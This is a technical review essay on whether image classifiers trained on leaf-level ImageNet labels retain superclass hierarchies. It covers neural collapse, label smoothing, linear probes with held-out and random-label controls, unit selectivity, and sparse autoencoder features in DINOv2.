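For ResNet-18 this means that the cosines have a standard deviation of at least 0.03, more than the 0.014 that a clear "dog" direction would produce in the example with dog breeds. Some classes must be closer together than others, although the bound doesn't determine which ones. The loss doesn't favor placing beagle close to tabby, so any tendency to put related classes together would again have to come from the photographs.

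### The loss function

Training with one-hot targets works against a hierarchy, but the effect fades. Training lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to that class's probability. If a classifier shown a beagle photograph assigns "tabby" a probability of 0.001 and "airliner" a probability of 0.0000001, the tabby score falls much faster, which gradually evens out the two. As both probabilities approach zero, so do the reductions, which helps to explain why equal distances take so long to appear.

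Label smoothing, a common change to the targets, keeps up the pressure. It mixes the one-hot target with an equal share for every class:

$$q_i = (1-\delta)\,[i = y] + \frac{\delta}{K}$$

The bracket is 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target for every wrong class is 0.0001. Training now lowers the tabby score, because 0.001 is too high, and raises the airliner score, because 0.0000001 is too low. The loss reaches its minimum only when the two are equal. The smoothed target gives every wrong class the same small value, unlike the soft labels that Bertinetto and colleagues built from a category tree.

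*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) was an early report of this effect. Label smoothing pulled the examples of each class into tight clusters and removed information about which classes resemble one another, and the networks became worse teachers for smaller networks. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared a range of losses on ImageNet. Several improved accuracy over plain cross-entropy and separated the classes more strongly, but their features were less useful for other tasks.

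More recently, Massion and colleagues proved that with balanced classes, the examples converge on their class means whatever the targets, but the arrangement of those means can depend on the targets. With one-hot targets, the means are equidistant. Experiments with cross-entropy support the same result for smoothed targets, though it is still unproven in Massion and colleagues' squared-error model. After centring, smoothed targets are just one-hot targets scaled by $1-\delta$, so they contain no hierarchy that the means could reproduce.

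We can infer little about flat training from a model whose targets contain a tree. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learns to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names and does not collapse even after extensive training. One reason the paper gives is that the model replaces freely adjustable class weights with numerical codes for these names, which already reflect the taxonomy.

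### Test photographs and earlier layers

Neural collapse is a claim about training photographs. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) summarises two studies that disagree about whether it extends beyond them. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) concluded that it occurs only on the training set, while Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) found that it also occurs on test photographs and even on new classes.

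On ImageNet, the collapse can't carry over completely to test photographs. If every test photograph lay at the mean of its own class, a classifier that picks the nearest mean would make no mistakes. The ResNet of Papyan and colleagues misclassified more than a third of them, and Malashin and colleagues found no collapse on validation photographs, which the network had not seen in training. The network's representations of new photographs could therefore still reflect the hierarchy even if the class means did not.

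Symmetrical class means give every class a region of the same shape, but the photographs need not be spread symmetrically over those regions, so a classifier may still confuse some pairs of classes more than others. The symmetry therefore does not establish the stronger conclusion that Papyan and colleagues drew from it, that there is "no tendency towards higher confusion between any two classes than any other two".

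In ResNet-50, the third stage matched WordNet about as well as the penultimate layer did, which suggests that a hierarchy could survive in earlier layers even if long training erased it from the last one. For each layer of a ResNet, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, found the class mean nearest to each photograph and checked whether it agreed with the network's final answer. Disagreement fell from layer to layer, and within most layers it kept falling after training error had reached zero. So collapse spreads back from the end of the network, but it is weaker in earlier layers. Their measure depends on how tightly examples group around their means, and it doesn't show whether the means in earlier layers are equidistant.

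### Class means in an ImageNet network trained to collapse

Malashin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what happens to the hierarchy. They trained a ResNet-152 for 350 epochs using the recipe of Papyan and colleagues. The network reached almost 100% accuracy on the training photographs and about 65% on new ones.

They first repeated the collapse measurements on their three superclasses (animals, artefacts and everything else) instead of the 1,000 leaf classes. They took the mean of a superclass to be the average of its class means, and its weights to be the average of its classes' final-layer weights. Some properties of collapse appeared for the superclasses early in training, before they appeared for the leaf classes. This fits the finding that networks learn broad distinctions first.

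The superclass means did not become equidistant, but they would not have done so even if the leaf classes had been perfectly equidistant, so this result is not evidence that the hierarchy survived. The three superclasses contain 522, 398 and 80 classes. With equidistant leaf classes, any groups of these sizes, even random ones, would have means with pairwise cosines of −0.85, −0.31 and −0.24, whereas the cosines between three equidistant means would all be −0.5. The mean of the smallest group would also be 3.5 times as long as that of the largest, because averaging over more classes cancels more of their differences.

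A superclass and its leaf classes also cannot each collapse completely to a single point. If all animals shared one point, beagles and tabbies would share it too, and the network could not tell them apart. Any convergence of a superclass early in training must therefore weaken as its leaf classes separate.

Collapse on ImageNet was only moderate at the leaf level. Malashin and colleagues then used UMAP to map both individual training photographs and class means. The hierarchy seemed to disappear from the maps of photographs by the end of training, but in the maps of class means it weakened gradually and was still visible in the final epoch. They attribute the difference to averaging, which removes noise, and expect a larger network trained for longer to collapse completely.

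The difference may also arise because UMAP relies on each point's nearest neighbours. Once the beagle photographs have gathered around their mean, nearly all the nearest neighbours of a beagle are other beagles, so UMAP has almost no information about which other class is closest. A hierarchy could then disappear from the map of photographs even if the distances between class means still contained it.

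The map of class means has the opposite weakness, because UMAP rescales local distances and can turn very small differences into visible groups. Random errors would not group the classes according to WordNet, so some of the hierarchy must have remained, but the map doesn't show how much. The share of variance between superclasses would be a better measure, because its value under complete collapse is known to be 0.2%.

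This was a single network, and few other studies have directly measured whether class means keep the similarities of their photographs. WordNet alignment in ResNet-50 peaks in the middle of training, which also suggests that the hierarchy weakens without disappearing.

### Finer classes inside coarse labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu changed the labels to see whether the photographs or the labels determine the penultimate layer. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs without regard to meaning: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five coarse labels until it classified every training photograph correctly, and kept training it for a long time afterwards.

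By the usual measures, the network's activity collapsed into five equidistant clusters. But inside each cluster, photographs of the two original classes formed separate groups, which were still there after 1,000 epochs. To measure how much information was left, the researchers split each cluster in two with an algorithm that didn't see the original labels. They then used the ten resulting groups as labels to train a linear classifier on the network's frozen activity. They used the original labels only for scoring, when they matched the ten groups to class names in the way that gave the highest accuracy. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, almost as high as that of a network trained on those classes from the start.

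The result depended on how different the merged classes looked. On CIFAR-100, the researchers first trained with the 20 official superclasses, which group similar things together. Within "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. The original classes separated much better when the researchers merged the same 100 classes at random. The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings.

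*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a related result for photographs of organisms. Networks trained to name only the biological family kept information about the species, and kept more of it with a penultimate layer of 512 numbers than with one of 64.

These experiments show that a network can look collapsed and still keep structure from its training photographs that is not in the labels. But they recover narrow classes from a network trained on broad labels, whereas the question here is whether broad categories can be recovered after flat training, which uses only narrow labels. The coarse-label network kept some differences *within* a label, so its examples had not fully converged on their class mean. A hierarchy above the leaf labels requires some *between*-label similarities to be stronger than others, so the class means must not all be equidistant.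 A network could keep the difference between puppies and adult beagles inside "beagle" and still place the beagle mean equally far from the tabby and airliner means.

The loss is also asymmetric between fine and coarse labels. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) points out that training on fine labels also minimises the loss on coarse ones. Training on species therefore rewards getting the family right, whereas training on families does not reward telling species apart. This makes it surprising that the coarse-label network kept the original classes, but much less surprising that a leaf-label network separates superclasses, since it must do so to separate their leaves. A probe can separate the superclasses even when the class means are equidistant.

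In an experiment that received less attention, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also tested whether a network trained on more specific labels still learns the broader classes. They split each of the ten classes at random into two and trained a network on the 20 resulting labels. Both halves of "dog", for example, contained the same kinds of photographs, so the network could tell them apart only by memorising each photograph's label. Early in training, the network's representations of the photographs formed ten clusters that matched the original classes. By the end, the two halves of each class had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to the other classes, whereas complete collapse would have made all 20 class means equidistant.

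So labels that treated the halves as unrelated did not completely erase their similarity, at least in this network. But the halves were as similar as two classes can be, and beagles and tabbies have much less in common.

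## What a successful probe does and does not show

A successful linear probe is weak evidence for a hierarchy, because in a good classifier a probe can also pick out sets of classes that have nothing in common. Even if long training made all class means equally far apart, a probe could still tell animals from everything else, which is enough to show that the superclass can be decoded.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

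To fit a probe, the researcher records the frozen network's activity $h(x)$ at one layer for a set of labelled photographs. The probe has one weight for each number in that layer, plus a constant. For a yes-or-no question such as "animal or not?", it turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{animal} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h(x) + a)}}$$

Training changes only the probe's weights $v$ and constant $a$. It lowers the average of $-\log p$ for the correct answer, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) describes a typical recipe. It applies this kind of regression to the penultimate layer and uses separate validation photographs to choose the penalty's strength from 45 values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^5$.

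The score is the probe's accuracy on photographs that were not used to train it, and it should be compared with a baseline. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 398 are animals, so a probe that always predicts "not an animal" is right about 60% of the time.

A superclass probe can be trained on leaf labels alone. Malashin and colleagues fitted theirs on the 1,000 leaf labels and counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right superclass. This worked better than fitting on the three superclasses directly. Their 95.5% accuracy for the last stage of ResNet-18 therefore partly measures how well that stage separates the leaf classes.

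### Why a probe can find any group of classes

Flat training forces the network to make its leaf classes separable by the last layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* gives this as the reason classes become easier to separate with depth. Once the leaf classes are separable, a probe can find a superclass by adding up the scores of its member classes.

The addition is easiest to follow when the class means are equidistant. Take $K$ means $m_i$ of length one, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between every pair. Choose any group $G$ of $g$ classes and use the sum of their means as the probe's weights, $v = \sum_{i \in G} m_i$. The means then project to

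$$v \cdot m_i = \frac{K-g}{K-1} \ \text{ inside the group}, \qquad v \cdot m_j = -\frac{g}{K-1} \ \text{ outside it}$$

The gap between the group's value and the value for all other classes is $K/(K-1)$, whichever classes are in the group. With $K = 1{,}000$ classes, the 398 animals project to 0.603 and the others to −0.398. If we draw 398 classes at random, they project to 0.603 too. "Animal" is therefore perfectly decodable from these class means, but so is a random group that includes both beagles and airliners.

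Even if the means aren't exactly equidistant, a linear probe can separate every possible grouping of them as long as none is an exact weighted average of the others (allowing negative weights), because the probe can then assign any value to each mean. This condition can only hold in a layer with at least $K-1$ numbers, and ResNet-50's penultimate layer is wide enough.

Photographs scatter around their class means, so the width of the gap matters. The vector $v$ gets longer as the group grows, and the actual distance between the two sides along the probe's direction is

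$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{g\,(K-g)\,(K-1)}}$$

When the classes are split into two equal halves, the gap between the halves is 0.67 with 10 classes, 0.20 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000, although any two class means stay more than 1.4 apart. A probe for a large superclass therefore works only if the photographs lie close to their class means, and the same is true of a probe for a random group of classes of that size.

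An experiment in *NBDT* fits this calculation. It averages the final-layer weights of a flat-trained ResNet-18 over the leaf classes below each node of a tree, then uses these averages to classify photographs through a series of decisions. If the final-layer weights line up with the class means, the averages point in the same directions as the sums above. Without further training, leaf accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10, from 75.9% to 61.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 64.1% to 45.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Narrower gaps could explain why accuracy fell further with more classes, but a tree with more classes also has more decisions to get wrong. A fitted probe can do better than an average because it can give less weight to noisy directions.

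### The held-out class test

A probe may recognise animals because it has learned a list of animal classes or because it has learned something that animals share. To tell which, researchers can train the probe on some of the leaf classes the network was trained on and test it on others.

The calculations here are this reference's own. Take ten equidistant classes, five animals and five vehicles, so that every cosine is $-1/9$. Hold out the beagle, and let the probe's direction be the sum of the other four animals minus the sum of the five vehicles. The projections are

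$$\text{fitted animal: } 1 - \tfrac{3}{9} + \tfrac{5}{9} = \tfrac{11}{9}, \qquad \text{fitted vehicle: } -\tfrac{4}{9} - \left(1 - \tfrac{4}{9}\right) = -1, \qquad \text{beagle: } -\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{5}{9} = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

The midpoint between $11/9$ and $-1$ is $1/9$. The probe separates the nine fitted classes perfectly, but the beagle mean lies on the boundary. If beagle photographs scatter evenly around their mean, half of them fall on each side, so the probe does no better than chance on them.

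Now suppose the class means keep a tree structure and vary three times as much along the distinction between animals and vehicles as along each finer distinction. The cosine between two class means is then $1/11$ if the classes are in the same group and $-3/11$ if they are in different groups.

| Class means | Fitted animals | Fitted vehicles | Midpoint | Held-out beagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equidistant | 1.22 | −1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
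| Tree | 2.64 | −2.45 | 0.09 | 1.73 |

With the tree, the beagle lands well inside the animal side.

The fitting method can shift these positions slightly. A maximum-margin probe uses the average of each group instead of the sum. For equidistant classes, it puts the beagle 44% of the way from the vehicles to the animals, slightly on the vehicle side of the boundary, because it was fitted on more vehicles than animals. If the researcher holds out one class from each group, both methods put the held-out classes exactly on the boundary.

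This balanced version has a simple general formula. Let each group have $n$ classes, fit the probe on $q$ of them from each group, and let $r$ be the variance along the broad distinction divided by the variance along each finer one. Measured from the boundary, a held-out class lands at this fraction of the fitted classes' distance:

$$\frac{q\,(r-1)}{n + q\,(r-1)}$$

When classes are equidistant, $r = 1$ and the fraction is zero, however many classes the probe trains on. In the linear model with 60 classes per branch, the hidden layer had $r \approx 7.8$, for which the fraction is 10% with one fitted class per group, 53% with ten and 87% with 59. Squared distances between branches in that layer were only 11% larger than those within a branch. The held-out class test can therefore detect a hierarchy that barely affects pairwise distances, but only if the probe trains on many classes.

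*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found a similar effect in pretrained vision models. It fitted probes on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others, and every model did better when the fitted combinations were more varied. These probes were nonlinear, and some of the models had never trained on leaf labels, so the result is useful for designing the test but provides little evidence about flat training.

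The choice of threshold matters too. Yang and colleagues prove that parallel concept directions help a probe transfer when the new examples are first centred on the midpoint of their own two classes. Transfer is harder for a probe that keeps its old threshold, because the new classes may both have shifted in the same direction.

### Decoding without generalisation

Neuroscientists use the same test on brain cells. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear decoder on some experimental conditions, tested it on conditions it had not seen, and averaged its accuracy over all the ways of choosing which conditions to hold out. They point out that if every condition produces a random pattern across enough cells, a decoder can separate any grouping of conditions but does no better than chance on unseen ones. This agrees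 with the calculation for class means, because random patterns in many dimensions are nearly equidistant.

Researchers recorded 1,378 cells in two monkeys performing a task that switched without warning between two sets of rules. Shortly after a picture appeared, a decoder trained on activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex identified the current set of rules with about 90% accuracy, but it performed at chance on conditions it had not been trained on. Before the picture appeared, decoders generalised less well to such conditions on trials that the monkeys went on to get wrong, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly.

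Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Using the second hidden layer, a decoder could almost perfectly separate the digits in all 35 ways of dividing them into two groups of four. Only the two groupings used in training generalised to unseen digits better than chance. Someone using only ordinary probes would have concluded that the network had learned 33 categories that played no part in its training. The experiment is good evidence that the generalisation test works. It can't show whether flat training creates broad categories, because the network was trained on the two broad labels and not on labels for individual digits.

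### Random labels and other controls

Without holding out any classes, a researcher can test whether a probe finds a real superclass more easily than a random one. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed this check for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from those numbers. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so a probe had to memorise each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

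| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, so accuracy doesn't show how much a probe can memorise. Smaller training sets and penalties on large weights made some probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not consistently increase selectivity. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), so the choice of layer depends on which measure is used. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as the way to distinguish what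 a layer encodes from what a probe has learned by itself.

The control can be adapted to image classifiers by replacing words with leaf classes and parts of speech with superclasses, but its results then mean something different. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's internal activity can't already contain the random labels, after its prompt-based method scored 74% on such a control. This assumption is false for image classifiers, because the penultimate layer is used to identify the leaf class, which determines the random group. A linear probe can therefore do well on random groups without being unusually powerful. Low selectivity then means that "animal" is no easier to read from the layer than an arbitrary list of classes.

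The more accurate a classifier is, the less selectivity it can show. When Malashin and colleagues looked up the superclass of ResNet-50's predicted leaf class, accuracy was ten points higher for the real superclasses than for random ones. Neither accuracy can be lower than the leaf accuracy of 79%, so the difference can't exceed 21 points. On training photographs that a network classifies perfectly, the difference is zero whatever the network's internal geometry.

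*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids this problem by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to a receiver who already has the internal activity. If a real superclass is easier to learn than a random group, its labels take fewer bits to send, even when a probe eventually reaches the same accuracy on both. If the class means were perfectly equidistant and every class had the same scatter, both would need the same number of bits.

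Random groups don't protect against every shortcut. If most animals in the photographs stand on grass and most vehicles on roads, a probe could sort even held-out classes correctly by their backgrounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning help it recover a correct answer. States from early steps do so more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising early steps. The control shuffles the real labels among states from the same step, and all 50 of the main probes still did better than probes trained on the shuffled labels. With photographs, a researcher could likewise shuffle the labels "animal" and "vehicle" among images with the same background.

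The backgrounds are there before training, so the held-out class test needs an untrained network as a baseline, as class distances do. Hewitt and Liang recommend control tasks in addition to such baselines.

### Classes the network never trained on

A researcher could also test the probe on classes that were missing from the network's own training. This measures something different from the held-out class test, though it looks like a stricter version of it. Suppose a network has ten equidistant class means, and the activity for a fox, which is not one of the ten classes, lands halfway between the beagle and tabby means. A probe that uses the sum of all five animals minus the sum of all five vehicles gives the fox a score of $10/9$, the same as the animals it was fitted on. The fox passes because its activity resembles that of two known animals, even though the ten class means contain no hierarchy.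 In the same network, the beagle would still land on the boundary if it were left out of the probe's training.

Success at learning new classes is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, explain why a classifier can often learn a new class from a few examples. For two classes with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, they measure the spread of the photographs relative to the distance between the means:

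$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_1 + \text{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}$$

They show that if training makes $V$ small for many classes, it should also be small for new classes drawn at random from the same source. Each new class then forms a tight cluster, and a few examples are enough to locate it. But $V$ can be just as small for fox and beagle as for fox and truck, so the theory doesn't predict which known classes a new class such as fox will be near.

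In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) tested transfer to PASCAL, an image dataset with 20 object categories. They removed every matching class from ImageNet, trained AlexNet on the remaining 771, and then trained it further to locate PASCAL objects. It scored 57.8 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for a network first trained on all 1,000 classes and 41.3 for one that started from random weights. Features learned from other classes therefore provided almost all of the benefit of pretraining. But the further training changed the network's weights and used labels for the new classes, so the result shows that the features were useful, not that the network already had an "animal" direction.

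In another experiment, which is closer to the question, they split ImageNet into two halves and compared a network trained on one half with a network trained on everything, refitting only the last layer of the latter to the same half. When the split was random, the network trained on everything did better. When one half held mostly living things and the other mostly inanimate objects, it did worse on both halves. Learning about poodles seems to help a network recognise huskies, but learning about fire engines does not, which suggests that related classes share features. The disadvantage may depend on how long the network trains, since the added classes did improve results on the inanimate half when all the layers were trained for much longer.

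The training recipe also affects what a probe can find. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reports that some forms of regularisation that improve ImageNet accuracy make penultimate-layer features much worse for new tasks. If a transfer test fails on one network, the cause may therefore be that network's recipe rather than training on only the most specific labels.

### The nearest published tests

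Huh and colleagues also write that a network trained on the 1,000 leaf classes can distinguish broader classes that were never used as labels. Their evidence is the difference between AlexNet's accuracy on a broad class and its average accuracy on the leaf classes inside it. The difference was large for mammals, birds and fruit, whose members look alike, and small for tools and home appliances. However, this difference is calculated from the network's predictions of the leaf classes it was trained on. It also tends to be larger for large groups, because a group with a fifth of all classes would include about a fifth of random errors.

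Other experiments with unfamiliar classes use a network or method that already has the tree. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018) assigns a new object to its closest known superclass, but supplies the taxonomy in advance. *Multilayer Dense Connections for Hierarchical Concept Classification* (2020) uses 16 PASCAL categories to test a network designed to predict superclasses, and its results show that the choice of tree can affect the score. For 56% of photographs of trains, the network predicted "self-propelled vehicle", reached through "container" and "wheeled vehicle", but the tree used for scoring had trains under "conveyance".

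*NBDT* reports the closest published test of a flat-trained network. A ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 classified photographs of other classes from TinyImageNet, and an answer counted as right if the predicted leaf class belonged to the correct superclass. On 71 classes of animals and vehicles, the network was right 66% of the time. That is not impressive, because always answering "animal" would have done better if more than two thirds of the photographs showed animals. The network was right 51% of the time for carnivores versus hoofed animals, and 69% for motor vehicles versus ships and aircraft. Random guesses among the ten classes would be right 20% of the time in these two tests, since two of the ten belong to the correct superclass. The network does tend to assign new objects to related classes, but the test used its answers and not a probe, and the photographs came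 from a different collection than the training images.

Peterson and colleagues got a less favourable result when they measured how far networks extend a new label beyond its first few examples. A network trained only on the most specific labels showed an extremely weak tendency to extend the new label to the wider everyday category.

The decisive experiment, which seems to be rare, is to fit a superclass probe on some of a flat-trained classifier's leaf classes and test it on others that the network was also trained on. A researcher could do this with an existing ResNet-50 without retraining the network, but would have to choose the held-out classes carefully. An "animal" probe fitted on 119 dog breeds may classify a beagle correctly by using features common to dogs rather than to all animals. A fairer test would leave out whole branches, for example by fitting the probe on mammals and artefacts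 and testing it on birds, fish and other kinds of artefact. If the probe then did no better than one fitted on random groups of classes, its success on the classes it was fitted on would be evidence only that the network can tell its leaf classes apart.

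## Whether a superclass has its own feature, and whether the network uses it

A probe that picks out dogs may only be adding up 120 separate breed detectors. The third and fourth claims are stronger. The third is that the network has a feature for "dog" itself, which responds to every breed and little else. The fourth is that the network uses this feature when it classifies dogs.

Two equally accurate classifiers could represent dogs differently. The first has one unit for each breed and no other units for dogs. The second also has a unit that responds to all dogs, and its breed units record only what distinguishes one breed from another. A probe can decode "dog" from both, but switching off the dog unit in the second network lowers the score of every breed. Switching off the beagle unit in the first doesn't change the other breeds' scores.

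Researchers often intervene on a direction instead of a unit, by subtracting from the activity whatever lies along some weighted sum. This has a small effect on the whole group even in a network without a dog feature. Take 1,000 equidistant class means of length one, let the final weights equal the means, and use the sum of the 120 breed means as the direction. Removing it from the activity for a beagle lowers the score of every breed by

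$$\frac{K-g}{g\,(K-1)} = \frac{880}{120 \times 999} \approx 0.0073$$

The beagle's own score was 1, so it loses 0.7%. The same happens with any 120 classes that include the beagle, even if they are unrelated. If the breeds instead have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, the loss is about 11%. An intervention on "dog" is therefore informative only when compared with the same intervention on random groups of classes.

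### Single units in GoogLeNet

Alsallakh and colleagues looked for group-selective units in GoogLeNet, also called Inception-v1, after flat training on ImageNet. They averaged each unit's response over all the photographs of each class. To find the units most relevant to a group, they ranked every unit by the ratio

$$R = \frac{q_{\text{in}}}{q_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $q_{\text{in}}$ is the response level that three quarters of the group's photographs exceed, and $q_{\text{out}}$ is the level that three quarters of all other photographs stay below.

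A ratio of 1 is a lenient standard for a small group. A "dog" unit could reach it by responding above some level to 75% of the dog photographs and 25% of the rest. With 120 breeds and 880 other classes, only 29% of the photographs above that level would be of dogs. The averages for each class are a useful check because they show what else a unit responds to.

No unit in an early layer singled out wheeled vehicles, but in a later layer the highest-ranked units separated them from the other classes. Some of the units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detect a pose that photographs of both share. No unit responded much more strongly to "devices" than to other classes. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that devices vary so much that the network develops separate features for each class of device, which fits the small advantage Huh and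 colleagues found for tools and home appliances.

This is direct evidence for the third claim in a network trained on leaf labels, but it holds for only some superclasses. It also lacks a control using random groups of classes. A layer has many units, and the best of them might rank fairly well for a random group too. Selectivity also doesn't establish what a unit detects. A wheel detector would respond to most wheeled vehicles, but it would be detecting a part rather than a category. Alsallakh and colleagues report that group-level features often depend on shape, pose or background, and that background matters for fishes. A unit that responds to open water could therefore be mistaken for a fish unit unless it was tested on images of water without fish.

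### Sparse autoencoders and absorption

A unit that responds to both vehicles and mammals is hard to name. One explanation for such units is that a network represents more features than it has units, so that each feature is a direction spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without using labels. It turns a layer's activity $x$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds $x$ from it:

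$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

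The sparsity term works against hierarchies. Suppose a network represents a beagle as $d + b$, where $d$ is a "dog" direction, $b$ is a "beagle" direction, and the two have length one and are at right angles. The autoencoder can rebuild this perfectly in several ways, depending on how much of $d$ it mixes into the direction of its beagle feature:

| Direction of the beagle feature | Activity of the dog feature | Activity of the beagle feature | Sparsity term, divided by $\lambda$ |
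|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $0.6d + 0.8b$ | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| $0.71d + 0.71b$ | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The last row has the lowest sparsity penalty. In that case, the dog feature doesn't activate on beagles, even though the network represents them as dogs. This is called absorption. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general feature failing to activate on some examples of its concept, which specialised features cover instead. The paper distinguishes absorption from splitting, in which several features share one concept.

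Absorption can hide both a superclass feature and the network's use of it. An autoencoder may have no complete "dog" feature even when the network has one. Switching off the autoencoder's dog feature would also leave the network's response to beagle images unchanged, because the beagle feature contains the "dog" information for those images.

Klotz and colleagues deal with splitting by matching a concept to a small group of features and counting the concept as present if any of them is active. That works for an attribute such as a striped belly, but for a superclass it brings back the problem with probes, because a group of 120 breed features would match "dog" perfectly.

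### Features that cover a WordNet category

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) searched DINOv2, a large Vision Transformer, for features that match WordNet categories. Each of DINOv2's 40 layers updates the class token, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the whole photograph. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features for each layer.

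For a feature $k$, let $C_k$ be the set of ImageNet classes it is active on. Their lowest common ancestor $h_k$ is the smallest WordNet category that contains them all, and $L(h_k)$ is the set of all leaf classes in that category. The two measures are

$$\text{height} = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{\omega \in C_k} \text{dist}(\omega, h_k), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

Height is the average number of links from the classes up to the ancestor, so it measures how broad the category is. Coverage is the share of the category's leaf classes that the feature responds to.

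As an example, take a tree in which "animal" contains "dog" (beagle, basset, pug) and "cat" (tabby, Persian):

| Classes the feature is active on | Lowest common ancestor | Height | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | Beagle | 0 | 1 |
| Beagle, basset | Dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| Beagle, basset, pug | Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Beagle, basset, pug, tabby | Animal | 2 | 0.8 |
| Beagle, tabby | Animal | 2 | 0.4 |

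Only the third row describes a complete "dog" feature. A feature for a single class always has full coverage, as in the first row, so coverage needs to be read together with height.

Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one stray class can lower a feature's coverage too much. The effect can be large with the full set of 1,000 classes. If a feature responds to all 120 dog breeds and also to airliners, its lowest common ancestor is close to the root and its coverage is about 0.12. A feature they found in layer 24 has almost the same coverage, 0.119, although it responds to only seven kinds of bird out of the 59 leaf classes under its ancestor. Olson and colleagues do not state how strongly a feature must respond to count as active on a class, and coverage depends on that choice.

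In layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many dissimilar ones. Later layers had more features with high coverage. Layer 36 had 90 features, less than 1% of its total, that responded to several classes and covered their category completely. They included features for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. These four categories are all much narrower than "dog". ImageNet has only two classes of whale, for example, the grey whale and the orca.

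The same team's follow-up, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), counted features with coverage above 0.99 across all 40 layers. It found 479 among 491,520 autoencoder features, 6 among the same number of random directions, and none among the network's 61,440 original units. Random directions aren't sparse, so the comparison favors autoencoder features partly because they are. Still, a random set of classes very rarely makes up a complete WordNet category, so luck can't explain 479 cases.

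The 2025 study's results show that later layers match the hierarchy better than early ones. A linear classifier performed poorly on the class token from early layers, few autoencoder features were active there, and the features with high coverage were in later layers. The discussion says that early layers match better, but this is probably a mistake, because the abstract also places the hierarchy in later layers. These results concern only the class token, so early layers might still hold broad categories in the activity for individual patches of the photograph.

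DINOv2 learned from photographs without labels, so these results don't test training on leaf labels. They do suggest that photographs alone can give a network features for some superclasses. Training on leaf labels might preserve such features, or it might weaken them because one-hot targets make every pair of classes equally different.

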